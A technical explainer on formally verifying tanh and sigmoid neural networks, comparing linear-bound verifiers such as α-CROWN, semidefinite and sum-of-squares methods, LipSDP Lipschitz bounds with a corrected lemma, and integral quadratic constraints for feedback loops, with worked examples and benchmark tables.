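The verifier has to prove that f is positive. The true minimum is 0.334, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where the two pre-activations are −2 and 0. The bound depends on the lower line for the first neuron at −2 and the upper line for the second neuron at 0:

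| Lines | Lower line, first neuron | Upper line, second neuron | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| smallest enclosed area | 0.065 | 0.527 | −0.075 |
| tangents at the endpoints | 0.119 | 0.671 | 0.164 |
| best choice for each neuron | 0.119 | 0.527 | 0.307 |
| exact sigmoid values | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.334 |

(Zhang and colleagues give −0.079 and 0.177 for the first two rows because they round the coefficients of the lines.) The lines with the smallest area are closer to the curve overall, but they fail to prove the property because they are loose at −2 and the weight of 7 multiplies that error. Lines that touch the curve at the endpoints are exact there, so they do better despite being much looser in the middle.

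Zhang and colleagues found the same inconsistency when they compared three existing tools, each of which chooses lines by a fixed rule, on 20 image-recognition networks. VeriNet certified the largest perturbations on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven, often by small margins. Choosing the best lines for a whole network is a non-convex problem, so they addressed two special cases. For networks with one hidden layer, they searched for the lines with gradient methods, and for networks with no negative weights, they proved that a particular rule is optimal. In these cases, their method certified perturbations up to 251% larger than the earlier tools did.

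α-CROWN treats the choice of lines as an optimisation problem for every network. As *SDP-CROWN* explains, the verifier describes the valid lines by adjustable parameters and improves the final bound by gradient ascent. For a tanh neuron, a natural parameter is the point where the tangent touches the curve. Every setting of the parameters gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time. In the example above, the best lines give 0.307.

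Even the best lines lose precision because they bound each neuron separately. In the earlier example, tanh(x + 0.1) − tanh(x) with x between −1 and 1, any valid upper line for the first neuron is at least 0.127 at x = 0, and any valid lower line for the second is at most −0.055 there. No choice of lines can prove an upper bound below 0.18 on the difference, while the pairwise quadratic constraint proves a bound of 0.1.

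### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem into smaller cases can close the gap, because the curve is nearly straight on a short interval and the two lines fit it closely. If the upper line on each part is the tangent at its midpoint, splitting [1, 3] at 2 reduces the total area between the lines from 0.171 to 0.049. Splitting at 1.75 instead reduces it to 0.040, because the curve bends more near 1.

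The verifier α,β-CROWN combines optimised lines with this kind of splitting. If the first bound is inconclusive, it can split the input box in two and compute a new bound for each part. The property holds once every part has a sufficient bound. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which instead splits the pre-activation intervals of individual neurons. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN and covers tanh, the sigmoid and many other functions.

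GenBaB chooses where to split a neuron from a table of points computed in advance for each type of function. These points minimise the area between the linear bounds on the two parts. To choose which neuron to split, it estimates how much each split would improve the final bound, reusing linear bounds it has already computed. The gains can be large for functions that bend a lot. On a network with four layers of 100 neurons and sine activations, GenBaB raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%.

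A ReLU neuron needs at most one split, at zero, because it is linear on either side. A tanh neuron is never exactly linear, so the verifier may have to split the same neuron many times. The number of cases can double with each round of splitting. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN processes tens of thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor. The verifier returns an inconclusive result if it runs out of time.

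The same approach works for derivatives of networks, which matter for stability proofs in continuous time. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) added linear bounds for the derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid to α,β-CROWN. On the paper's control problems, the extended verifier was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a general solver for formulas over the real numbers.

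### Polynomial multipliers for a whole network

Before the 2026 method, Newton and Papachristodoulou combined two sectors per neuron with sum-of-squares certificates for the whole network. They placed the tip of one sector at a chosen point xₘ on the right half of the curve. One edge of this sector is tangent to the curve farther left, and the other meets the curve at the right end of the pre-activation interval. The second sector mirrors the first when the interval is symmetric.

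For tanh on [−3, 3] with xₘ = 1, the tangent touches the curve at x = −0.458 and the sector has slopes 0.117 and 0.816. At x = 0, the two sectors together allow outputs between −0.055 and 0.055. At x = 2, the two sectors and the IBP output bounds allow outputs between 0.878 and 0.995, and the true value is 0.964. With the same output bounds, a single local sector through the origin would allow outputs between 0.663 and 0.995 there.

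The certificates use the Positivstellensatz, a 1974 theorem about systems of polynomial inequalities. If a system has no solution, an algebraic identity proves it. To prove that an output never exceeds γ, the verifier shows that the network's constraints and "output greater than γ" have no common solution.

Such identities can prove facts that the S-procedure cannot. In the earlier example, u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 imply uv ≥ 1, but constant multipliers could not prove it. With the polynomial multiplier v², the proof takes one line:

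(uv + 1)(uv − 1) = v²(u² − 1) + (v² − 1).

The right-hand side is nonnegative and uv + 1 is positive, so uv ≥ 1.

Newton and Papachristodoulou look for sum-of-squares multipliers of a fixed degree. Constant multipliers give the S-procedure, while quadratic ones can give tighter bounds but need larger matrices. Each multiplier involves only two neighbouring layers, so the program still splits into blocks, as it does in the chordal method for DeepSDP. With quadratic multipliers, a block for two layers of five neurons each has up to 66 monomials, and a block for two layers of 25 has up to 1,326. Newton and Papachristodoulou found that quadratic multipliers required too much computation at 25 neurons per layer, so they used constant ones there.

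They compared the method with α,β-CROWN and with DeepPoly, a fast linear verifier, on networks with two inputs, two outputs and random weights:

| Network | Polynomial method, constant multipliers | Polynomial method, quadratic multipliers | α,β-CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid, 5 layers of 25 | 71.0 s | too expensive | 38.9 s | 0.05 s |
| tanh, 12 layers of 5 | 2.0 s | 462 s | 208 s | 0.2 s |

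The polynomial method gave the tightest bounds on both networks, but each row covers a single network. All the methods also ran on a four-core processor, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it is designed for graphics processors.

The difference in speed was larger on very deep networks. α,β-CROWN took more than 1,000 seconds on a network with 100 layers of one neuron each. This is little evidence of its value in practice, because such a network is a chain of monotone functions, and evaluating it at the two ends of the input interval gives the exact range. Deep sigmoid networks with random weights can also be unusually easy for another reason. In an earlier version of the experiments, the outputs of a network with ten layers of 50 neurons converged almost to a single point.

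### The 2026 benchmark

Khalife and colleagues tested far more networks. They varied the number of inputs (10, 20 or 40), hidden layers (2, 4 or 6) and neurons per layer (16, 32 or 64), which gives 27 architectures. For each one, they generated 100 tanh networks with random weights and two outputs, and let every input range from −1 to 1. They then compared the widths of the output intervals from five methods:

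- the semidefinite program with the nine fitted constraints;
- the same program with only the generic sector bound and value bound;
- α-CROWN, with 20 rounds of optimisation and no branch and bound;
- NNV, which represents sets of possible values as star sets (polytopes written in terms of a few shared coefficients);
- CORA, which uses zonotopes (boxes that a linear map has stretched and sheared).

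The table shows how much wider each method's intervals were than those from the fitted constraints, averaged over the 100 networks. Negative values mean the intervals were narrower, which is better.

| Inputs | Layers | Neurons per layer | Generic constraints | NNV | α-CROWN | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | +72.4% | +35.7% | −1.5% | +15.8% |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | +94.7% | +57.2% | −24.5% | +10.7% |
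| 10 | 2 | 64 | +87.7% | +68.8% | +2.0% | +25.1% |
| 10 | 6 | 64 | +87.7% | +82.8% | +10.1% | +22.4% |
| 40 | 2 | 16 | +38.7% | +35.5% | +2.6% | +15.7% |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | +93.3% | +61.4% | −13.8% | +10.0% |
| 40 | 2 | 64 | +73.0% | +65.4% | +18.7% | +22.7% |
| 40 | 6 | 64 | +84.4% | +87.6% | +24.8% | +29.1% |

Across all 27 architectures, the generic constraints gave intervals 38.7% to 94.8% wider than the constraints fitted to the tanh curve, so fitting removed 28% to 49% of the interval width. NNV's intervals were 35.5% to 103.8% wider than those from the fitted constraints, and CORA's were 10.0% to 36.4% wider.

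The generic constraints are a weak baseline because they include no offset sectors, no sectors adapted to each neuron's interval and no constraints between neurons. Well-placed offset sectors might recover much of the improvement, but the benchmark doesn't include them.

The fitted constraints generally gave tighter intervals than α-CROWN on the wider networks tested. With 16 neurons per layer, α-CROWN's intervals were 7.9% narrower on average, and its advantage grew with depth. With 32, the fitted constraints were tighter in nearly all cases. With 64, they were tighter for every depth and number of inputs, and α-CROWN's intervals were up to 26.6% wider. More inputs also generally favoured the fitted constraints. Khalife and colleagues connect these results to a known loss of precision in linear relaxations on wide networks.

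α-CROWN likely does better on narrow, deep networks partly because its lines adapt to each neuron. The fitted constraints are the same for all neurons and must hold from −20 to 20, even for a neuron whose pre-activation stays between 1 and 2. Fitting new constraints on shorter intervals would make them tighter but would require more sum-of-squares checks.

### What the extra tightness costs

The next table gives the average time per network, in seconds, for the upper and lower bounds on both outputs.

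| Inputs | Layers | Neurons per layer | Fitted | Generic | NNV | α-CROWN | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 3.35 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | 3.66 | 0.65 | 1.24 | 23.16 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 2 | 64 | 10.82 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 4.03 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 6 | 64 | 300.8 | 14.6 | 18.1 | 22.6 | 0.108 |
| 40 | 2 | 16 | 1.65 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 3.80 | 0.012 |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | 6.29 | 0.84 | 1.55 | 22.44 | 0.028 |
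| 40 | 2 | 64 | 17.67 | 2.55 | 1.79 | 3.29 | 0.040 |
| 40 | 6 | 64 | 378.0 | 17.6 | 22.3 | 21.7 | 0.123 |

The fitted program has nine multipliers per neuron, compared with two in the generic one. This made the fitted program 21 times slower on the largest networks. Its running time also grew quickly with the total number of neurons, while α-CROWN's depended mostly on the number of layers.

CORA, which uses zonotopes, was the strongest competitor to the generic constraints (the sector and value bounds alone). Its intervals were narrower for every architecture, and on the largest networks it took 0.12 seconds, compared with 17.6 for the semidefinite program with those constraints. The fitted constraints improved on CORA's intervals, but took about 3,000 times as long on the largest networks.

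The times for α-CROWN are not directly comparable with the others because it ran on a GPU in Google Colab, while the other methods ran on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i9. Its time barely changed between 16 and 64 neurons per layer, which suggests that most of it was fixed overhead. A GPU could probably process many networks or many parts of the input box at once in about the same time, but the benchmark doesn't measure this.

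### A trained controller

Training gives weights a structure that random weights lack, so the differences may not carry over to networks in use. Khalife and colleagues also tested a trained tanh controller for a fixed-wing aircraft. It has 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and four outputs. They split the outputs into two pairs and bounded each pair in 180 directions, with every normalised input between −1 and 1.

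The bounds from the fitted constraints were on average 6.4% tighter than NNV's and 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's. On random networks with the same two layers of 64 neurons, NNV's intervals had been more than 65% wider. The 6.4% figure compares bounds in many directions and the 65% figure compares interval widths, which are slightly different measures, but the advantage over NNV was about ten times smaller and the advantage over α-CROWN almost disappeared. This is only one controller, but the result is a reason not to expect the random-network margins in practice.

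The fitted method took 28.5 seconds for all the directions, compared with 18.6 for NNV, 3.6 for α-CROWN and 0.19 for CORA. That is about 0.08 seconds per direction, whereas networks with the same hidden layers took 2.7 to 4.4 seconds per bound in the benchmark. Khalife and colleagues do not explain this difference. Part of it may come from setting up the programs only once, since the programs for different directions share nearly all their data.

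Khalife and colleagues then checked the fitted method's bounds with α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, and it confirmed them. Branch and bound can therefore prove bounds on this controller that a single pass of α-CROWN does not prove.

This also matters for the benchmark, which compares single passes rather than results after equal time. On the largest networks, α-CROWN could run about 17 times while the fitted program runs once, and more often if it processes several cases in parallel. It is unclear whether that would close a 25% gap. With 40 inputs, splitting every input once would create about a trillion boxes, so the verifier would need a good method for choosing splits. The semidefinite program could also use branch and bound, but each case would take minutes instead of seconds.

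### Combining linear and semidefinite bounds

Quadratic constraints and linear bounds both give valid intervals, so a verifier can run both methods and keep the tighter limit at each end. It can also use one method to improve the other. On ReLU networks for aircraft collision avoidance, Khalife and colleagues computed bounds on the hidden neurons by semidefinite programming and passed them to α-CROWN, which made its output intervals about 33% narrower. The hidden-neuron bounds stay valid when branch and bound splits the input, so the slow semidefinite computation has to run only once.

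*SDP-CROWN* builds the combination into the linear bounds. It handles inputs that vary within a ball, meaning that the sum of their squared changes is limited. Ordinary linear verifiers compute their bounds over the smallest box containing the ball. With n inputs, the corners of this box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so with 100 inputs the bounds must hold at points ten times as far out as necessary.

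*SDP-CROWN* keeps the slopes of the lines and computes a better constant term. Suppose a layer has inputs xᵢ, activation function φ and output weights cᵢ, and the linear bound has slopes gᵢ. If the inputs lie within distance ρ of a point x̂, then Σcᵢφ(xᵢ) ≥ Σgᵢxᵢ + h holds with

h = Σᵢ minₓ [cᵢφ(x) − gᵢx + (λ/2)(x − x̂ᵢ)²] − λρ²/2

for any λ ≥ 0. The single multiplier λ couples all the neurons in the layer, and the verifier can optimise it together with the slopes. For ReLU, each minimum has a simple formula. The improved bound can be up to √n times tighter.

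The effect was large on a ReLU network with about 65,000 neurons that classifies small colour photographs. *SDP-CROWN* verified 63.5% of the test images, while α-CROWN verified 2.5% and a version with branch and bound verified 5.0%. A method that multiplies simple limits on how much each layer can amplify a change verified 47.5%, so the ordinary linear bounds were especially poor in this setting. The 2026 tanh benchmark used boxes, which suit linear verifiers better.

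The formula for h also holds for tanh, because it depends on the limit on the distance, not the shape of φ. With tanh, the minimum for each neuron has no simple formula, but it involves only one variable, so a program could bound it numerically or store values in a table. The published derivation and experiments cover only ReLU.

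## How do quadratic constraints bound a network's sensitivity to its input?

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. A verifier can find an upper bound on this constant by applying quadratic constraints to the difference between two runs of the network. The best-known program of this kind, LipSDP, often gives a much smaller bound than multiplying the norms of the layers. However, unless the inputs stay in a known region, its bound for tanh is the same as for any other function with slopes between 0 and 1.

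### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′,

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. An upper bound on L gives a robustness guarantee for every input at once. If a classifier's highest score exceeds all the others by at least m, then changing the input by less than m/(√2 L) cannot change the label. DeepSDP, by contrast, needs new programs for every image.

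Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so practical methods compute upper bounds. The simplest bound is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Tanh never increases the distance between two numbers, so a network with one hidden layer has L ≤ ‖W¹‖‖W⁰‖, and each further layer multiplies the bound by the norm of its weight matrix. This bound doesn't use the fact that tanh is increasing, since it would hold for any activation whose slope stays between −1 and 1.

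### LipSDP for one hidden layer

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, use that fact. Run the network on two inputs, and write Δx for the difference between the inputs, Δv for the difference between the pre-activations and Δz for the difference between the hidden outputs. For each neuron, the two runs give two points on the tanh curve, and the slope restriction for these points is

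Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0.

This is an incremental constraint, meaning that it involves only differences. The biases cancel, which leaves Δv = W⁰Δx and Δf = W¹Δz.

The goal is to prove ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for the smallest possible ρ. Give each neuron's constraint a nonnegative multiplier and put the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T. The S-procedure then requires

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W¹Δz‖² − 2ΔzᵀT(W⁰Δx − Δz) ≥ 0 for all Δx and Δz.

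This holds exactly when the matrix

```
 ρI       -W⁰ᵀT
-TW⁰    2T - W¹ᵀW¹
```

has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix is linear in ρ and T, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite program, and √ρ is an upper bound on L.

The choice T = ‖W¹‖²I is always feasible with √ρ = ‖W¹‖‖W⁰‖, so the LipSDP bound is never larger than the product of norms. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) gives the corresponding choice for networks of any depth.

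For deeper networks, LipSDP stacks the differences from all the layers in one vector, as DeepSDP does with the values themselves. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer has one per layer. On a network with a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took 735 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 473. For a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces of five layers and multiplied the bounds for the pieces, which ignores how the pieces interact. The computation took 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and under 4 with LipSDP-Layer.

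### A two-neuron example

Consider the network

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

Apart from the signs of some weights, the network f comes from *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* by Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), who chose it because it stays within 0.085 of the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. The steepest slope of f is about 0.93.

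LipSDP gives a bound of 1. If p and q are the outputs of the two neurons, the certificate is

(Δx)² − (Δp − Δq)² = 2Δp(Δx − Δp) + 2Δq(Δx − Δq) + (Δx − Δp − Δq)².

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the output never changes by more than the input. This bound is tighter than the product of norms because it uses monotonicity. Both neurons increase with x, so their changes partly cancel when the network subtracts one from the other. The product of norms also covers changes in opposite directions.

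### Why pairwise coupling fails for differences

For a single input, two neurons with the same activation function satisfy a pairwise constraint, because both of their input-output pairs lie on one curve. The same constraint on differences would be

(Δz₁ − Δz₂)((Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)) ≥ 0,

and this is false for tanh. Suppose the first neuron's pre-activation moves from 0 to 1 and the second's from 5 to 6. Both input changes are 1, but the output changes are 0.762 and 0.0001. The left-hand side is about 0.762 × (0 − 0.762) = −0.58.

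The original LipSDP paper included this coupling. Its Lemma 1 allows T to contain a term for every pair of neurons, and the most accurate variant, LipSDP-Network, relies on these terms. The proof of Lemma 1 is wrong because it applies a result that requires all the neurons to have the same function. When a neuron's input changes from v to v + Δv, its output changes by tanh(v + Δv) − tanh(v). As a function of Δv, this is a copy of the tanh curve, shifted by an amount that depends on v. The proof correctly bounds the slopes of each copy between 0 and 1, but neurons with different starting points have different functions.

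Pauli and colleagues found the error and gave counterexamples. In the network above, choose

```
 1  -1
-1   1
```

as T. Then TW⁰ = 0 and W¹ᵀW¹ = T, so the LipSDP matrix has no negative eigenvalues even when ρ = 0. The program would therefore "prove" that f is constant, although f falls from 1.02 at x = 0 to −0.03 at x = π/2. The correction is to allow only diagonal T. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer already meet this condition, so the error doesn't affect the original paper's main comparison with other methods, which used those two.

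*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) repeats the correction in a footnote. But a July 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still takes the set of allowed matrices from Lemma 1.

### What is lost for tanh

Adding the value bounds to LipSDP as constraints does not improve its sensitivity bound. Two tanh outputs differ by less than 2, so 4 − (Δz)² ≥ 0 is a valid constraint. If LipSDP gave this constraint a multiplier τ ≥ 0, the remainder in the S-procedure would be −4τ when all the differences are zero. The remainder must be nonnegative, so τ has to be zero.

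The bound does not use the oddness of tanh either, because oddness constrains the sums v + v′ and z + z′, where the prime marks the second run, and the differences do not determine these sums. The bound uses only the range of slopes of tanh, so a ReLU network with the same weights gets exactly the same bound.

The sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, but the original paper and several later ones use slopes from 0 to 1. This makes the bound too large by a factor of four for each hidden layer, or by a factor of 1,024 for a network with five hidden layers.

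Losing the biases can matter even more. The table shows networks that differ only in their biases and in one sign.

| Network | Largest slope | LipSDP | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) | 0.93 | 1 | 2 |
| tanh(x) − tanh(x) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| tanh(x + 1) + tanh(x − 1) | 1.08 | 2 | 2 |
| tanh(x) + tanh(x) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

LipSDP's bound has to hold for the worst-case biases. If a network sums d neurons whose biases are far apart, their steep regions do not overlap and the sum's largest slope stays near 1, but LipSDP gives a bound of d. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for tanh and ReLU, and points out that the overestimate can multiply from layer to layer.

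The third row also shows a problem with how Fazlyab and colleagues judged their results. They compared LipSDP's bound with ‖W¹W⁰‖ (for deeper networks, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices), which they call a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In the third row this norm is 2, well above the true constant of 1.08. It is a lower bound on what LipSDP can return, because LipSDP's bound must also hold for the identity function, whose slope is also between 0 and 1 and which would turn the network into the linear map W¹W⁰. A LipSDP result close to this norm may therefore still be far from the true constant.

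A program could recover some of the lost information by keeping the values from both runs instead of only their differences. The pairwise constraint holds within each run, and for tanh(x) − tanh(x) it is enough to prove that the constant is 0. Keeping both sets of values requires a vector about twice as long.

### Local slope bounds

Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, bound the sensitivity over a limited set of inputs instead. They first compute an interval for every pre-activation by propagating linear bounds through the network. On each interval, they take the smallest and largest derivative of the activation function, α and β, and use the constraint

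(Δz − αΔv)(βΔv − Δz) ≥ 0.

For tanh on [1, 3], α and β are the chord-slope bounds from earlier, 0.010 and 0.420. The local sector's slopes would be wrong here because they apply only to chords that start at the origin.

In the two-neuron example, let x lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The pre-activations then lie in [0.5, 1.5] and [−1.5, −0.5], and on both intervals the activation's derivative is between 0.181 and 0.786. With these slope limits, LipSDP gives a bound of 0.786 − 0.181 = 0.606, which is exactly the largest slope of f on this range. With a lower limit of 0, the bound would be 0.786, so the bound depends on both ends of the slope range.

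Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits. For one image, the global bound was 14.38, which guaranteed that the label would stay the same for changes of up to 0.0277 per pixel. The local bound was 6.75, which raised the guaranteed change to 0.0589. Allowing a larger change enlarges the region and raises the local bound, so they found the guaranteed change by bisection. On random tanh networks, the local bound rose towards the global one as the input region grew.

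### Faster bounds for deep networks

Recent work replaces the single large matrix inequality with a small computation for each layer. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, combine this with local slopes, for inputs within a given distance of a centre point. At each layer, the method

1. bounds how sensitive each pre-activation is to the network's input;
2. multiplies this by the radius of the input region to get an interval around the neuron's value at the centre;
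3. finds the range of slopes on that interval;
4. solves a small semidefinite program for the layer's multipliers and passes one matrix on to the next layer.

The total computation grows linearly with depth. Splitting the large inequality does not loosen the bound for given multipliers, but choosing the multipliers one layer at a time can give a looser bound than solving for all of them together. For very small regions, the bounds came close to the exact sensitivity at the centre.

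Xu and Sivaranjani's printed formula for the upper slope of tanh is wrong when the interval contains zero. It uses the derivative at the endpoint nearer to zero, which gives 0.42 on [−1, 1], although the slope at zero is 1. A program that followed it could return a number below the true Lipschitz constant.

Syed and Hu avoid semidefinite programming. They start from ECLipsE-Fast, an earlier method that computes one multiplier per layer from a formula, and show that scaling this multiplier by any number c between 0 and 2 also gives a valid bound. ECLipsE-Fast uses c = 1, which gives 1.41 in the two-neuron example, while c = 1.9 gives 1.03, close to LipSDP's 1. If the network adds the two neurons instead of subtracting them, c = 1 is best and gives 2, while c = 1.9 gives 4.6. The best c therefore depends on the next layer's weights, which ECLipsE-Fast does not use when it sets the multiplier.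 Since every c in this range is valid, a program can try several and keep the smallest bound. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses these formula-based bounds for networks in feedback loops.

These methods discard the lower slope bound in different ways. Syed and Hu assume slopes between 0 and 1 throughout. The fastest version of Xu and Sivaranjani's method computes local slope bounds but replaces every positive lower bound with 0, because its formula requires it.

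Rescaling can also tighten the bound given by the product of norms. Dividing a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number changes the product, but it remains a valid bound on the original network. For tanh, the rescaled network computes a different function, but the bound still holds because the scaling cancels in the derivative. On a ReLU network for handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues reduced the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds by searching for good scale factors. ECLipsE, which solves a small semidefinite program per layer, reached 17.88 in nearly five minutes, so rescaling alone achieved more than half of ECLipsE's reduction.

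### Training under a Lipschitz bound

A designer can also keep the bound small during training, but LipSDP's matrix contains products of the multipliers and the weights, so it is not jointly linear in them. Pauli and colleagues fix the multipliers T and set the lower slope to 0, which makes an equivalent form of the condition linear in the weights. Their algorithm then alternates between ordinary training steps and semidefinite programs that lower the Lipschitz bound.

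They tested it on a tanh network with 50 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits:

| Training | Test accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| penalty on squared weights | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 s |
| penalty on the LipSDP bound | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

Penalising the LipSDP bound made it 11 times smaller with almost no loss of accuracy, but training took about 45 times as long.

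ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, object that a lower slope of 0 discards information about tanh. This is true on a bounded region, as the drop from 0.786 to 0.606 in the example shows. Over all inputs, however, the slope of tanh comes arbitrarily close to 0, so Pauli and colleagues lose nothing by using 0 for a global bound. ul Abdeen and colleagues change variables so that they can keep a positive lower slope and optimise the multipliers together with the transformed weights. For tanh, the resulting bound holds only on the region where they computed the slopes, although they call their constraint global. On handwritten digits, they report a bound of 9.8 with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 13.2 and 96.3% for the method of Pauli and colleagues.

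A second method, for larger networks, constrains each layer separately. Its bound is the product of the layers' norms, so it loses LipSDP's advantage. It also checks each layer in only a few random directions, so the bound holds only with high probability. Computing each layer's norm exactly after training would make the bound certain.

Kuang and colleagues argue that the product of norms is a good constraint for training, even though it is a loose bound on ordinary networks. Training that keeps the product small can find weights for which it is close to the true Lipschitz constant. They also replace tanh or ReLU with a pair of outputs, cos(x) and sin(x). The pair moves around a circle at constant speed as x changes, so it never flattens out as tanh does. Trigonometric identities also make separate biases unnecessary. On classification tasks, networks that combined both ideas reached a lower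 training loss than networks built on semidefinite constraints for most of the Lipschitz limits tested.

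## What do integral quadratic constraints add when signals change over time?

An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is a quadratic inequality on whole signals, summed or integrated over time. Because a neuron applies the same function at every step, an IQC can relate its output at one step to its output at another. In a feedback loop with a single tanh neuron, these relations can be enough to prove that the signals decay to zero when the sector bound is not. The odd symmetry of tanh also helps here, but biases break it. Value bounds do not fit the classical IQC form.

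### A neuron in a loop

Control engineers developed IQCs for feedback loops in which a linear system and a nonlinear function feed each other. They call this a Lur'e system. Here is one with a tanh neuron, where vₖ is the pre-activation at step k and wₖ is the output:

vₖ₊₁ = 0.5vₖ − 2wₖ − 0.92wₖ₋₁,  wₖ = tanh(vₖ).

The linear part is one of six test cases in *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers* (Carrasco, Heath and colleagues, 2018). The goal is to prove that v returns to zero from every starting point.

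If the function were linear, wₖ = κvₖ, the loop would return to zero for every slope κ from 0 to 1.087. The slopes of tanh lie between 0 and 1, but this does not prove that the loop with tanh returns to zero. The function φ(v) = max(v, −1) also has slopes between 0 and 1, and with it the loop can repeat the values 2.262, −2.472, −1.317 forever.

A proof must therefore use a property that tanh has and max(v, −1) lacks. With one neuron there are no pairs to couple, so the sector bound is the only purely quadratic constraint left at a single step. The sector bound proves stability for slopes up to 0.651, which does not cover tanh.

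### Two ways to write an IQC

Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, set out the general framework. In its frequency-domain form, a function φ satisfies the IQC given by Π if

∫ (v̂(ω), ŵ(ω))\* Π(ω) (v̂(ω), ŵ(ω)) dω ≥ 0

for every input signal v with finite energy, where w = φ(v). Finite energy means that the sum or integral of v² over all time is finite. The hats denote Fourier transforms, which split a signal into frequencies, and the star denotes the conjugate transpose. For each frequency ω, Π(ω) is a 2 × 2 matrix that equals its own conjugate transpose. If Π is the same at all frequencies, the IQC is an ordinary quadratic constraint added up over time. If Π varies, values at different times interact.

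The time-domain form uses a filter Ψ, a linear system with memory that takes in v and w and produces a signal z. The constraint is

Σₖ zₖᵀ Q zₖ ≥ 0

for a constant matrix Q. By Parseval's theorem, which equates energy in time with energy in frequency, the two forms agree when Π = Ψ\*QΨ. A filter with one unit of memory, for example, can output zₖ = (vₖ, wₖ, wₖ₋₁), and Q can then multiply the current input by the previous output.

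### The one-step constraint

Suppose φ(0) = 0 and φ has slopes between 0 and 1. Set w₋₁ = 0. Then for every horizon n,

Σₖ₌₀ⁿ (vₖ − wₖ)(wₖ − wₖ₋₁) ≥ 0.

For tanh, the proof uses the function

F(w) = w·artanh(w) + ½ ln(1 − w²) − ½w²,

whose derivative is artanh(w) − w. At w = wₖ this derivative equals vₖ − wₖ. It increases with w, so F is convex, and its smallest value is F(0) = 0. A convex function lies above its tangents. Comparing F(wₖ₋₁) with the tangent at wₖ gives

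(vₖ − wₖ)(wₖ − wₖ₋₁) ≥ F(wₖ) − F(wₖ₋₁).

When we add these inequalities from k = 0 to n, the right side telescopes to F(wₙ) − F(0), which is nonnegative. The same argument covers the other functions in the class, because each has its own convex F.

Individual terms in the sum can be negative. If v falls from 1 to 0.5, the second term is 0.038 × (0.462 − 0.762) = −0.011. The constraint holds only because the sum also includes the earlier first term, 0.182.

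Oddness gives a second version. If φ is odd, F is even, so F(−wₖ₋₁) = F(wₖ₋₁). Comparing F(−wₖ₋₁) with the same tangent gives

Σₖ₌₀ⁿ (vₖ − wₖ)(wₖ + wₖ₋₁) ≥ 0.

As a check, let v be the signal (1, −1). Then w = tanh(v) is (0.762, −0.762), and v − w is (0.238, −0.238).

| Function | Sum with wₖ − wₖ₋₁ | Sum with wₖ + wₖ₋₁ |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.182 + 0.363 = 0.545 | 0.182 + 0 = 0.182 |
| ReLU | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

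ReLU has slopes between 0 and 1 but is not odd, and it violates the version with the plus sign.

### At every horizon or only in total

The one-step constraint holds no matter which time step the sum ends at, so control engineers call it a hard constraint. A soft IQC requires only that the total over all time be nonnegative, so the running sum can be negative at some time steps.

A soft constraint appears as soon as we compare each output with the next one instead of the previous one. Write uₖ = vₖ − wₖ. The filter can only use values it has already received, so at step k it evaluates

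uₖ₋₁(wₖ₋₁ − wₖ).

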